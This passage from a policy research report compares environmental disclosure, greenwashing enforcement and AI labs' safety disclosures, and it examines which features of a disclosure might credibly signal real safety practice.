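Only the careful lab invites the tester, so customers can tell the two labs apart by the invitation. But if labs can keep half of the serious findings out of the published report, the careless lab's expected gain becomes 10 − 2 − (0.4 × 15) = $2 million. It then invites the tester too, and customers can no longer tell the labs apart this way. The same happens if the reward for seeming safe rises from $10 million to $15 million, even if the tester can publish everything.

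The distinction between hard and soft disclosure applies this idea to text. Hard disclosure, such as "the safeguards failed in 12 of 500 attacks", can be checked and is difficult to fake. Soft disclosure, such as "we are committed to rigorous testing", is general and easy for anyone to imitate.

### Why two environmental studies disagreed

Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that US companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more about the environment. Jorgensen and Soderstrom (2007) cite this as a negative relation between performance and disclosure. Legitimacy theory predicts this relation, since heavy polluters have the most to explain.

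In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) studied 191 companies from the five most polluting industries in the United States and found that those with better environmental performance disclosed more. They counted only voluntary disclosures, using a new index that gave 79 of its 95 points to hard items, such as pollution figures, and 16 to soft ones, such as statements of environmental vision.

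The scoring method can change which company appears to disclose more. In an invented example, a clean company publishes eight hard facts and two general statements, and a dirty one publishes three hard facts and twelve general statements. If a researcher counts everything, the dirty company discloses more, by 15 items to 10. If the researcher counts only hard facts, the clean company discloses more, by eight to three.

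Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns that fit legitimacy theory. According to *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a press release about the team's research, companies shamed into disclosure by bad publicity tended to give more soft information and did not necessarily improve. Both theories may therefore be partly right. Good performers may disclose more hard facts, while companies under pressure may make more general statements.

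But the two studies differed in more than their scoring, so the distinction between hard and soft items may not explain the whole reversal. Later results have also been mixed. A 2011 study by Clarkson and other researchers found that worse performers disclosed more. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with environmental rules.

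### Targets with numbers and dates

Moussa, Kotb and Helfaya (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of U.K. Environmental Targets Disclosure*, collected 3,911 environmental targets from the 2005–2013 reports of 96 large British companies. They called a target hard if it had both a number and a date, semi-hard if it had only one, and soft if it had neither.

Kingfisher, a home improvement retailer, set a hard target when it promised to cut carbon emissions from its delivery fleets by 20% between 2010–11 and 2020. Lloyds Bank's promise to "reduce the overall waste created" was a soft target. Across the sample, 40% of targets were hard, 40% semi-hard and 20% soft. Hard targets made up 35% of the targets set by companies in the most polluting industries and 48% in the least polluting ones.

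Companies with better environmental ratings disclosed more hard targets. Ratings were not significantly related to the number of soft or semi-hard targets, or to a combined score for all targets. A researcher who used only the combined score would have missed the link with hard targets.

Moussa and colleagues used performance ratings to explain which companies set hard targets. They did not test whether companies met their targets or polluted less after setting them. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. They partly reflect how well a company follows good management practice, so the rater may have given companies credit just for having targets.

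Moussa and colleagues cite a study of 198 large US companies in which better performers disclosed more quantifiable information. They also cite Meng and colleagues, who found that good performers gave more solid information and poor performers more soft information. Companies exposed as polluters disclosed more afterwards, but avoided mentioning their violations and fines.

### Does a company that reports behave better?

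*Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior* (Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer, 2024) found that voluntarily publishing a sustainability report was not a sign of good intentions. The study followed 487 of the world's largest companies from 2003 to 2013 and used a British database of critical news to identify misconduct, including pollution, corruption and abuses of workers.

The researchers calculated that companies had misconduct the year after issuing a report about 36% of the time, compared with 28% after a year without one. Reporting companies were also more likely to have misbehaved three years earlier (37% against 27%). Both patterns held after the researchers allowed for company size, industry and other factors. Companies with fuller disclosure, as scored by the financial data firm Bloomberg, also had more misconduct before and after disclosing.

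The researchers found a similar pattern after the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed clothing factories. Companies that signed an agreement to improve working conditions had more misconduct than other clothing companies both before and after signing, and their misconduct increased afterward.

The data came from critical news, so some of the difference may be due to attention. Journalists and campaigners may watch a company more closely once it has made a public promise, and a report gives them more to check. Reitmaier and colleagues reduced this problem by studying only very large companies, but they couldn't remove it. They also tried to isolate the effect of reporting by using a company's age and the share of its stock that trades freely. That works only if neither affects misconduct except through reporting, which is debatable because older companies may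 be better known to the press.

An earlier study by Christensen found fewer lawsuits over social responsibility in the year after companies issued a report. Reitmaier and colleagues suggest that the reports may have improved the companies' image and so protected them from legal action. Lawsuits are a narrower measure than news coverage, because most misconduct never reaches a court.

These results don't contradict those on hard targets. Bloomberg's score depends on how many items a company discloses, and a company can disclose many items without committing to anything.

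### Does outside assurance make a report more accurate?

Assurance is an outside party's formal opinion on whether a report is accurate. It should be a credible signal of accuracy, because a company with false figures risks having the assurer find them. But during the years these studies cover, assurance of sustainability reports was voluntary in most countries and had no universally accepted standard. In a 2015 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, only half of the large companies that bought assurance had it for the whole report. A company could therefore have its electricity figures checked but not its accident figures.

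Moussa and colleagues found that companies with assurance disclosed more hard targets but not more soft ones. They caution that assurance doesn't necessarily lead to better environmental performance. They also cite a 2015 study by Giovanna Michelon and colleagues, which found that assurance did little to improve disclosure and may have been largely symbolic.

These studies measured how much companies disclosed, not whether it was true, so they don't show whether assured reports are more accurate. Boiral found that highly graded reports left out most of the bad news. Some of those reports had an A+, where the plus meant that the company had obtained outside assurance, which gives some reason to doubt that assured reports are more accurate. The assurers may have checked the figures correctly without looking for what was missing.

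### Six features to look for in AI disclosures

The environmental evidence and the logic of costly signals suggest six features that might distinguish safer labs. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each.

| Feature | Why it could cost an unsafe lab more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | Outsiders can see when a model has crossed one | Tested only in environmental reporting: better-rated companies set more targets with numbers and dates |
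| Stated consequences | The lab is more likely to have to delay a launch | Plausible but untested |
| Reported failures | The lab has more failures to report, and worse ones | Tested only in environmental reporting, and indirectly: poor performers left out violations and fines |
| Reproducible methods | Outsiders who repeat a flattering test may get a worse result | Plausible but untested |
| Independent testers free to publish | The testers are more likely to find and publish a serious flaw | Tested only in environmental reporting, through assurance, with mixed results |
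| A record of past promises | The lab is more likely to have broken some | Tested only in environmental reporting, and indirectly: past misconduct went with later misconduct |

None of these features is graded "tested in AI", because nobody appears to have compared any of them with an independent measure of labs' safety practice.

A numerical threshold can create problems for the company that sets it, as happened at xAI. The company's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on cybersecurity tests, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. This sequence doesn't show why xAI removed them, but outsiders could see the conflict only because the draft was specific.

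A threshold needs a stated consequence, so that others can see if the lab breaks its promise. For example, a lab could write, "If the model passes this test, we will not release it until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards."

Reported failures are harder to interpret, because a lab may list more of them only because it searched more thoroughly. Researchers should give the most credit for disclosing failures that outsiders did not already know about, since a lab risks very little by admitting to one the press has already reported.

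A test is reproducible if an outsider could repeat it with the published settings and the version of the model that customers use. The lab also has to give outsiders enough access to try.

Researchers could measure a lab's record on past promises by the share of its dated commitments that it met on time. They would have to include promises that the lab has since deleted, which is easier when the lab publishes redlined revisions.

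### What studies of AI companies have measured

Lily Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, produced the most detailed scores for safety frameworks. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and vague promises scored less than firm ones.

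Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Scores were especially low on two of the six features. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

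The scores measure what a company has written, not what it does. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a lab with good practices and a sparse framework could score below one that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they cover its May 2025 policy.

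Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had satisfied them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed up only in July 2024.

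The evidence came entirely from the companies' own publications, so a zero could mean that a company had broken its promise or that it had kept the promise without publishing evidence. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score for it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security and seen no reason to describe it to potential thieves, while others hardly developed models at all. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from a commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. The scores therefore measure only publicly visible fulfilment, and a researcher would need inside evidence to determine whether the companies kept their promises.

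In the third study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings by US listed companies. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC action, investor lawsuits or even criminal charges. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

The researchers then read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 filings, including those of ten large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, often in general terms. Meta, for instance, warned that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". The technology companies often blamed harm to society on misuse by others, and seldom on their own decisions. None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous capabilities, such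 as helping someone build a weapon.

Legal liability does not guarantee hard disclosure, because a company can avoid liability for a specific false claim by saying something vague instead. The filings also need to cover only risks that matter to the business or its investors, so a company can leave out a danger to the public without breaking any rule. Liability is a useful sign of real safety practice mainly when a company makes a specific claim despite the legal risk.

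### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

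In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A lab takes a bigger risk when it gives up its veto over an outside review, which makes the review a stronger signal of real safety practice. Anthropic had kept the right to block METR's October review of its risk report, so readers couldn't know whether it would have allowed a much harsher one. Under the new arrangement, METR can publish a damaging conclusion without Anthropic's consent.

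The remaining controls could still weaken the signal, much as blocking half of the findings did in the two-lab example. Redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in the report, as happened with METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A delay could let a company launch a model before customers read about its flaws, and an agreed scope could keep evaluators away from the weakest safeguard. Companies may have good reasons for all of these controls. To judge how the companies use them, outsiders would need to know how much each company redacted, how long it delayed a report and what it placed out of scope.

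Both companies were already near the top of the framework scores, as costly signalling would predict. But they are also large companies under close public scrutiny, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### A study that could test the features

A researcher could code the six features in each lab's framework and system cards, then check whether they predict safety practice over the following six months. The measures of safety practice would have to come from outside the labs. They could include how often testers get past each model's safeguards with the same set of attacks, and whether embedded evaluators confirm narrow claims, such as how many conversations a monitor covers. The people who code the documents should not know these results.

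The main difficulty is the small number of labs. With only twelve, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.30, the study would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. Any correlation that did reach significance would be at least 1.9 times the true one, so the study would overstate how strongly the feature goes with real safety practice.

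Testing six features also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of them were linked to safety and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The researcher should therefore name one main feature in advance or require stronger evidence for all six.

Labs release several models a year, which helps a little. Five releases from each of twelve labs would make 60, and with 60 independent cases a correlation of about 0.25 would be enough. But releases from one lab share staff, templates and safeguards, so they are not independent. A common approximation is:

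Effective number of cases = number of releases / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of releases per lab, and *ρ* measures how alike one lab's releases are, from 0 (no more alike than releases from different labs) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.8, the 60 releases are equivalent to about 14 independent cases (60/4.2). The required correlation is then about 0.53, only slightly lower than with one release per lab.

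Repeated releases are more useful for comparing a lab with itself over time. If a lab starts to publish numerical thresholds, a researcher can check whether its safeguards then improve more than those of labs that changed nothing. This comparison controls for lasting differences between labs, such as size or a habit of secrecy, but not for other things that change at the same time, such as the model's abilities. A lab might also publish thresholds because it had just hired a better safety team, in which case the thresholds would be a good sign of the improvement but not its cause.

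### When labs learn to copy the signal

If customers or regulators start to reward one of these features, labs will look for easier ways to provide it. Reitmaier and colleagues cite evidence that companies that score high on environmental and social disclosure have largely met the rating agencies' requests for information, but don't necessarily operate more responsibly.

A lab could set a numerical threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. It could hire an outside tester with little expertise, or report many trivial failures and leave out a serious one. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria can't detect badly set thresholds or weak auditors, because the criteria measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

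Researchers can make imitation harder by scoring what a feature leads to rather than giving a point for its presence. For example, they could record whether any model has crossed a lab's threshold and what the lab did next. They could also count how often outside testers published something the lab would have preferred to keep quiet.

A record of kept promises probably takes longer to fake than any other feature of a disclosure, because a lab has to build it over years. But a lab can still build such a record by promising only what it was going to do anyway, so researchers would need to rate how demanding each promise is when the lab makes it, before anyone knows whether the lab will keep it.

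## How have regulators dealt with misleading environmental reports?

The risk of a fine for false claims gives a careless company less reason to imitate a careful one. Environmental regulators have tried to deter misleading claims for decades. They ban some claims, make companies prove others, specify what companies must report, require outside checks, and penalise those that mislead investors or customers. Since 2025, governments have narrowed or stalled several of these rules, largely because of their cost.

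### Banning misleading claims

Most countries ban deceptive advertising, so a regulator can often act against a false environmental claim without a special rule. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022, Walmart and Kohl's agreed to pay a total of $5.5 million after the FTC accused them of selling rayon as environmentally friendly bamboo.

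The FTC also publishes the Green Guides, which help companies avoid deceptive environmental claims. The guides advise against calling a product "eco-friendly" without explaining why. They also say a company should call a product "recyclable" without qualification only if at least 60% of the consumers it sells to have access to suitable recycling facilities. The guides are advisory, but the FTC can seek penalties for claims that break the underlying law. In 2023, the maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation, according to PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing*. Private groups also cite the guides when they sue companies.

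The FTC last updated its Green Guides in 2012. It began another review in 2022, but *It Isn't Easy Being Green* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes that review as stalled. *Earth Day Reminder* (National Law Review, 2026) told advertisers in April that the 2012 version remains the FTC's framework for judging environmental claims. Some states have set stricter rules, including California for the term "recyclable" and Colorado for "compostable".

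The European Union has banned some specific claims. Its consumer directive 2024/825 has applied since 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Updated Q&A on the Directive on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2026). Companies may no longer use vague terms such as "green" without clear evidence, according to Ferry Shipping News' *EU Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*. The directive also restricts "carbon neutral" claims that rest only on offsetting, which means paying for emission cuts elsewhere. Regulators can enforce a specific ban with less work because they don't have to show that a forbidden claim would mislead the average consumer.

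But an EU directive generally binds companies only once a country has written it into national law. In May, the Commission opened proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully done so, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims*. So the ban may have started late in some countries.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has had an anti-greenwashing rule since May 2024. Any claim an FCA-authorised firm makes about a financial product's sustainability must match the product's real characteristics and be fair, clear and not misleading. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices claims about consumer goods and services. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before that, it had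 to take the company to court.

### Making companies prove their claims

Under a simple ban on misleading claims, the regulator has to find a suspicious claim and gather evidence against it. A duty to substantiate claims moves much of this work to the company. If a manufacturer advertises that its detergent halves water pollution, the regulator can ask for the test results, and the manufacturer breaks the rule if it has none.

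The European Commission's Green Claims proposal of March 2023 would have required companies to get an independent verifier's approval before using an environmental claim. In a 2020 study, the Commission had found that 53% of environmental claims gave vague, misleading or unfounded information and 40% had no supporting evidence.

The proposed Green Claims Directive stalled in June 2025. The European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, called its procedures "overly complex" and asked the Commission to withdraw it, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025). Two days later, the Commission said it intended to do so. Hogan Lovells' *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive* explains that the Commission objected to an amendment extending the rules to 30 million micro-enterprises.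 Poland, which was negotiating for the member states, suspended the talks, and Italy withdrew its support. The proposal has not become law, but the Commission's 2026 work programme still lists it as pending, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

The EU's consumer directive still imposes a narrower duty. According to Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026), companies need third-party verification for sustainability labels and for claims about their future environmental performance. A company that tells consumers it will be carbon neutral by 2040 must also publish a realistic plan with measurable, dated targets.

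### Requiring the same figures from everyone

A company can obey all these rules and still talk only about its successes. Mandatory indicators limit what it can leave out, as the Toxics Release Inventory does for American factories. The broadest attempt at this is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which was cut back in 2026. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Smaller companies can still report voluntarily. Companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but now fall below these thresholds can get an exemption for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

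The EU also shortened the standards that specify what companies report. According to *Revised ESRS become law* by XBRL International, which maintains a digital reporting format, the new version took effect on 10 November 2026, applies to financial years from 2027 and has more than 60% fewer mandatory disclosures. XBRL International adds that the EU is moving towards compulsory machine-readable tags. The tags would let researchers compare thousands of reports without coding them by hand.

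Some of the changes should make impression management harder. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) gives numbers priority over narrative text, which leaves less room for an upbeat tone. With limited exceptions, companies "shall not" report immaterial information, which should make it harder to hide a bad figure among trivial ones. A company whose climate plan is not compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C must disclose this.

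Other rules give companies more discretion. Managers judge which pollutants are important enough to report, and they can use a "top-down" approach instead of assessing every impact separately. Companies need to report human rights incidents only if they are "substantiated verified" cases. Boiral, who compared mining and energy companies' reports with the news, also counted well-documented accusations, many of which would not meet this test.

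Companies may also omit trade secrets, classified information, details that threaten someone's privacy or security, and information that would seriously harm their commercial position if disclosed. AI labs give similar reasons for their redactions. Under the 2026 directive, however, companies may omit information on commercial grounds only in exceptional cases and must protect readers' interests when they do. The outside assurer's work covers these omissions.

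In the United States, the SEC voted 3–2 in March 2024 to make listed companies disclose climate risks and, in some cases, greenhouse gas emissions. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rules the next month. It stopped defending them in court in March 2025 and on 29 May 2026 proposed to repeal them, according to its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The SEC now argues that the rules exceeded its legal authority and cost more than they were worth.

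The SEC has proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which have never been in force, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Public comments on the proposal closed on 3 August, and the SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote since. California still requires many large companies to report certain emissions, with a deadline of 10 August 2026, and several other states are considering similar laws, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

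### Requiring an outside check

The EU requires assurance as well as a report, and assurance has two levels. For limited assurance, the assurer mainly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd, then states that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level auditors give on financial statements, requires more testing and ends with an opinion that the report is accurate.

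The EU had planned to consider moving from limited to reasonable assurance, but dropped the idea in 2026 to avoid raising companies' costs. It also postponed the deadline for common standards on limited assurance from October 2026 to July 2027. The EU acknowledges that the lack of common standards contributed to companies' complaints about their assurers' work. The Commission began consulting on draft standards on 12 November, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

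The EU therefore requires assurance for the largest companies, but only at the weaker level. An assurer who mostly asks managers questions is more likely to notice an inconsistent figure than a problem that the managers never mentioned.

### Three cases from claim to penalty

Regulators can also punish misleading statements without a special climate rule, under general securities and consumer law. Securities cases usually depend on whether a statement would matter to a reasonable investor, and consumer cases on whether it could affect what an ordinary customer buys. Venable notes that American companies would still have to consider climate matters under general disclosure and antifraud rules if the SEC repeals its climate rule.

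#### DWS and its missing procedures

DWS, a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, told clients that it built ESG factors into its investment decisions. In 2021 Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said publicly that the company had exaggerated how much it did so. The SEC investigated the American subsidiary and found that it had not properly carried out parts of its own ESG policy from 2018 to late 2021, and that it lacked adequate procedures to ensure its public statements were accurate. In September 2023 the subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million for the ESG violations without admitting or denying the findings.

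DWS had described a procedure, and its records showed whether staff had followed it, so the SEC did not have to decide whether DWS's investments were good for the planet.

Frankfurt prosecutors pursued DWS over vaguer claims, that it was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA". Police searched its offices in 2022, and in April 2025 the prosecutors fined it €25 million because these statements did not match reality. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been exuberant. The prosecutors could challenge the "DNA" claim, which looks impossible to disprove on paper, because they had internal evidence of how the company worked. An outsider coding its reports would not have had that evidence.

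#### Vanguard and its unscreened bonds

Vanguard's Australian business sold a bond fund it called "ethically conscious". It told investors that it screened out bond issuers with significant business in areas such as fossil fuels, tobacco and weapons. It made this claim in a dozen product documents, on its website and in interviews.

In February 2021, securities that nobody had researched or screened made up about 74% of Vanguard's fund by market value. Some of the fund's bonds came from issuers with ties to oil and gas. Vanguard found the problem and reported it to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which took the company to court. Vanguard admitted most of the allegations, and in September 2024 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$12.9 million.

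This was the easiest kind of misstatement to prove, because Vanguard had made a specific claim about its holdings and ASIC could compare them with the list of screened issuers.

How well such a penalty deters other companies depends on their chance of being caught. Suppose a false ethical label lets a fund with A$1 billion in assets charge an extra 0.1% a year, earning it A$1 million a year, or A$3 million over three years. A penalty of A$12.9 million then makes the label unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught is above 3/12.9, or about 23%. The real chance may well be lower, because regulators catch some companies only when an employee speaks out, as at DWS, or the company reports itself.

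#### TotalEnergies and its ambition

The French oil and gas company TotalEnergies told consumers on its website that it aimed to be a major player in the energy transition and to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society". Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company in 2022, arguing that it was still expanding fossil fuel production.

In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that these statements were a misleading commercial practice because customers could believe that buying energy from TotalEnergies helped to create a low-carbon economy, although its investment plans contradicted this. The court ordered the company to remove the statements or pay €10,000 a day, to publish the ruling on its website, and to pay each group €8,000. It rejected the groups' complaints about the company's statements on natural gas and biofuels.

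Nobody knows yet whether the company will achieve its ambition for 2050, so the ambition can't be false in the way Vanguard's claim was. The court instead compared it with what the company was doing at the time. That works when a company's conduct clearly contradicts its words and its plans are public. But the amount it had to pay was trivial for a company of this size, and the company could comply by editing a web page without changing any investment.

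### Do companies behave better when they have to report?

In 2021 Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz reviewed the research on mandatory sustainability reporting. They concluded that mandates could give investors better information and lead companies to change their conduct, but much of the evidence came from reports that companies had chosen to publish. They also warned that regulators must enforce common standards, not just set them, for reports to be comparable, because companies have different incentives and can apply the same words differently.

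The strongest evidence on conduct comes from rules that require specific figures. A 2010 law made listed American companies include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although these were already public on a government website. Christensen and three colleagues found that citations for violations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners were not covered. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Government inspectors issue the citations, so companies could not have produced that decline just by writing more flattering reports.

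Benedikt Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Using data from the EU's carbon market, they found that affected companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, with no significant change in profit margins.

A looser mandate in China also seems to have reduced pollution. Yi-Chun Chen, Mingyi Hung and Yongxiang Wang found that after companies had to publish social responsibility reports, industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities with the most affected companies. The companies that had to report also became less profitable.

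These results are more encouraging than Reitmaier and colleagues' finding that companies with voluntary reports had more misconduct. A mandate also covers companies that would not report voluntarily, and companies required to report can't use the existence of a report to suggest that they are unusually responsible.

### Less slanted, or just more alike?

There is much less evidence on whether mandates make reports more honest. In 2020 Gregory Jackson and colleagues compared companies in 24 wealthy countries. Those in countries that required non-financial reporting adopted more social responsibility activities, such as policies and programmes, but behaved irresponsibly no less often. Their activities also became more alike over time. Companies may have learned good practice from each other, or they may have adopted the same policies just because others had.

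France provides a longer test because in 2001 it began requiring listed companies to report on social and environmental matters. Jean-Noël Chauvey and colleagues compared the reports of 81 companies from 2004 and 2010. By 2010, the companies devoted more space to these subjects, and the quality of the information had improved somewhat but was still low. The law did not specify penalties for poor reporting, so the study is weak evidence about what a well-enforced mandate would do.

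The rise in language expressing certainty after the SEC's 2010 guidance is similarly hard to interpret. Companies may have had better information, or their lawyers may have settled on the same phrases.

A better study would compare companies' reports with news coverage, as Boiral did, both before and after a mandate took effect. If companies left out 54% of documented problems before the mandate and 30% afterwards, and companies without a mandate did not improve, the mandate would have reduced selective reporting. Readability and tone scores alone could not show this, because a standard template can change both without revealing any more bad news.

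### Companies that say less

Companies can also avoid trouble by keeping quiet about their environmental work, a practice called greenhushing. Xavier Font and colleagues compared the websites of small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with audits of their sustainability practices, and found that the businesses mentioned only about 30% of them. Font and colleagues suggest that the businesses played down these practices partly because they feared the message would put customers off, so regulation is not the only reason companies greenhush.

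Larger companies also seem to be saying less. For a report published in January 2024, the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed 1,400 companies with sustainability staff, and 58% said they were reducing their communication about climate. Many mentioned changing regulations or the risk of criticism. But South Pole sells advice to such companies and asked them about their own behaviour. The survey can't establish how much they had stopped publishing, or how much of the change was due to the law.

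When companies withdraw environmental claims, the harm depends on which claims they withdraw. Shoppers lose almost nothing if a company deletes "eco-friendly" from a label, but if it stops publishing its emissions target, outsiders can no longer check whether it is on course. Regulators can reduce this loss by combining bans on misleading claims with mandatory indicators, so that companies that drop their slogans still have to publish their figures. The SEC's retreat from mandatory climate disclosure leaves American companies freer to drop both, except where another law requires the figures.

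### The case against mandates

The most common objection is cost. Repealing the SEC's climate rules would save companies more than $7.9 billion, according to an estimate in West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. In Europe, EFRAG, the expert body that drafted the shorter standards, calculated that they would save companies about €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or €4.7 billion including the effects on their suppliers. The European Commission puts the €3.7 billion saving at 34% of baseline costs on average, which implies that the old standards would have cost about €11 billion over those five years. These figures are for EFRAG's draft, which the Commission later changed.

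EFRAG found the benefits to readers hard to quantify and described them mainly in words. This puts disclosure at a disadvantage in any comparison of costs and benefits, because a politician can quote the savings in euros but has no figure for what investors and campaigners lose.

Critics also argue that uniform indicators produce boilerplate. The SEC considers its climate rules inconsistent with having each company disclose what is material to its own business. A software company and a cement maker both have emissions, but only the cement maker's are likely to help investors much in judging its future. If the software company has to write about its emissions, it will probably use a standard paragraph.

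The other objection is that opponents could sue a company if a precise forecast it published proves wrong. Its lawyers may therefore prefer vague language, like the language companies often used for AI risks in their 10-K filings. The EU has tried to reduce this problem for estimates of how sustainability issues will affect a company's finances, by letting companies update them when they get new information without having to treat the earlier estimates as errors.

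Public pension managers, by contrast, urged the SEC to keep its rules, arguing that mandatory disclosure gives investors valuable information that isn't always available otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The mine and emissions studies suggest that requiring a few well-defined figures can also change companies' conduct. They do not show that it is worth adding more figures to an already long report, so the evidence best supports short mandates that focus on numbers.

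### False statements, tone and omissions

Enforcement works best against specific false claims. If a company says it screened every bond, followed a certain procedure or cut its emissions by 20%, a regulator can ask for the records. A regulator could also check an AI lab's claim that a filter covered all of a model's conversations, provided the regulator had the legal power to demand the logs.

Tone is much harder to regulate. American courts usually treat general optimism as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. The Frankfurt prosecutors and the Paris court acted against broad claims, but only where a company's conduct contradicted them. Regulators therefore have little to challenge in a report that is optimistic throughout but contains only true statements.

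The revised EU standards call for fair presentation, which could in principle cover misleading emphasis, such as a report that puts its successes in the summary and its failures in an appendix. But the European Commission specifies that fair presentation applies to the sustainability statement as a whole, not to each data point. An assurer would have to judge that the entire statement gave the wrong impression, which is difficult to defend when the client can point out that the report disclosed the failures.

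Whether a regulator can punish an omission often depends on what the company did say. Keurig, the American coffee company, stated in its annual reports for 2019 and 2020 that tests with recycling facilities had shown its plastic pods could be effectively recycled. It left out that two of the country's largest recycling companies had serious doubts and did not plan to accept the pods. This omission made its statement about the tests misleading, and in 2024 Keurig agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

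The SEC would have had a much weaker case against Keurig if the company had written nothing about recycling. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main antifraud rule, only over one that makes another statement misleading. If an AI company tells investors that its model resisted 95% of attacks but leaves out a harder test in which it resisted 40%, the published figure could be a misleading half-truth. If the company leaves out both results, it has made no statement for the omission to make misleading, and only a law on reporting such tests would require it to disclose them.

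## What do AI disclosure laws require, and which lessons have they taken?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws on what AI developers must disclose about severe risks. The laws use some of the same tools as environmental regulation, but leave developers much freer to decide what to measure.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue over $500 million in the previous year.

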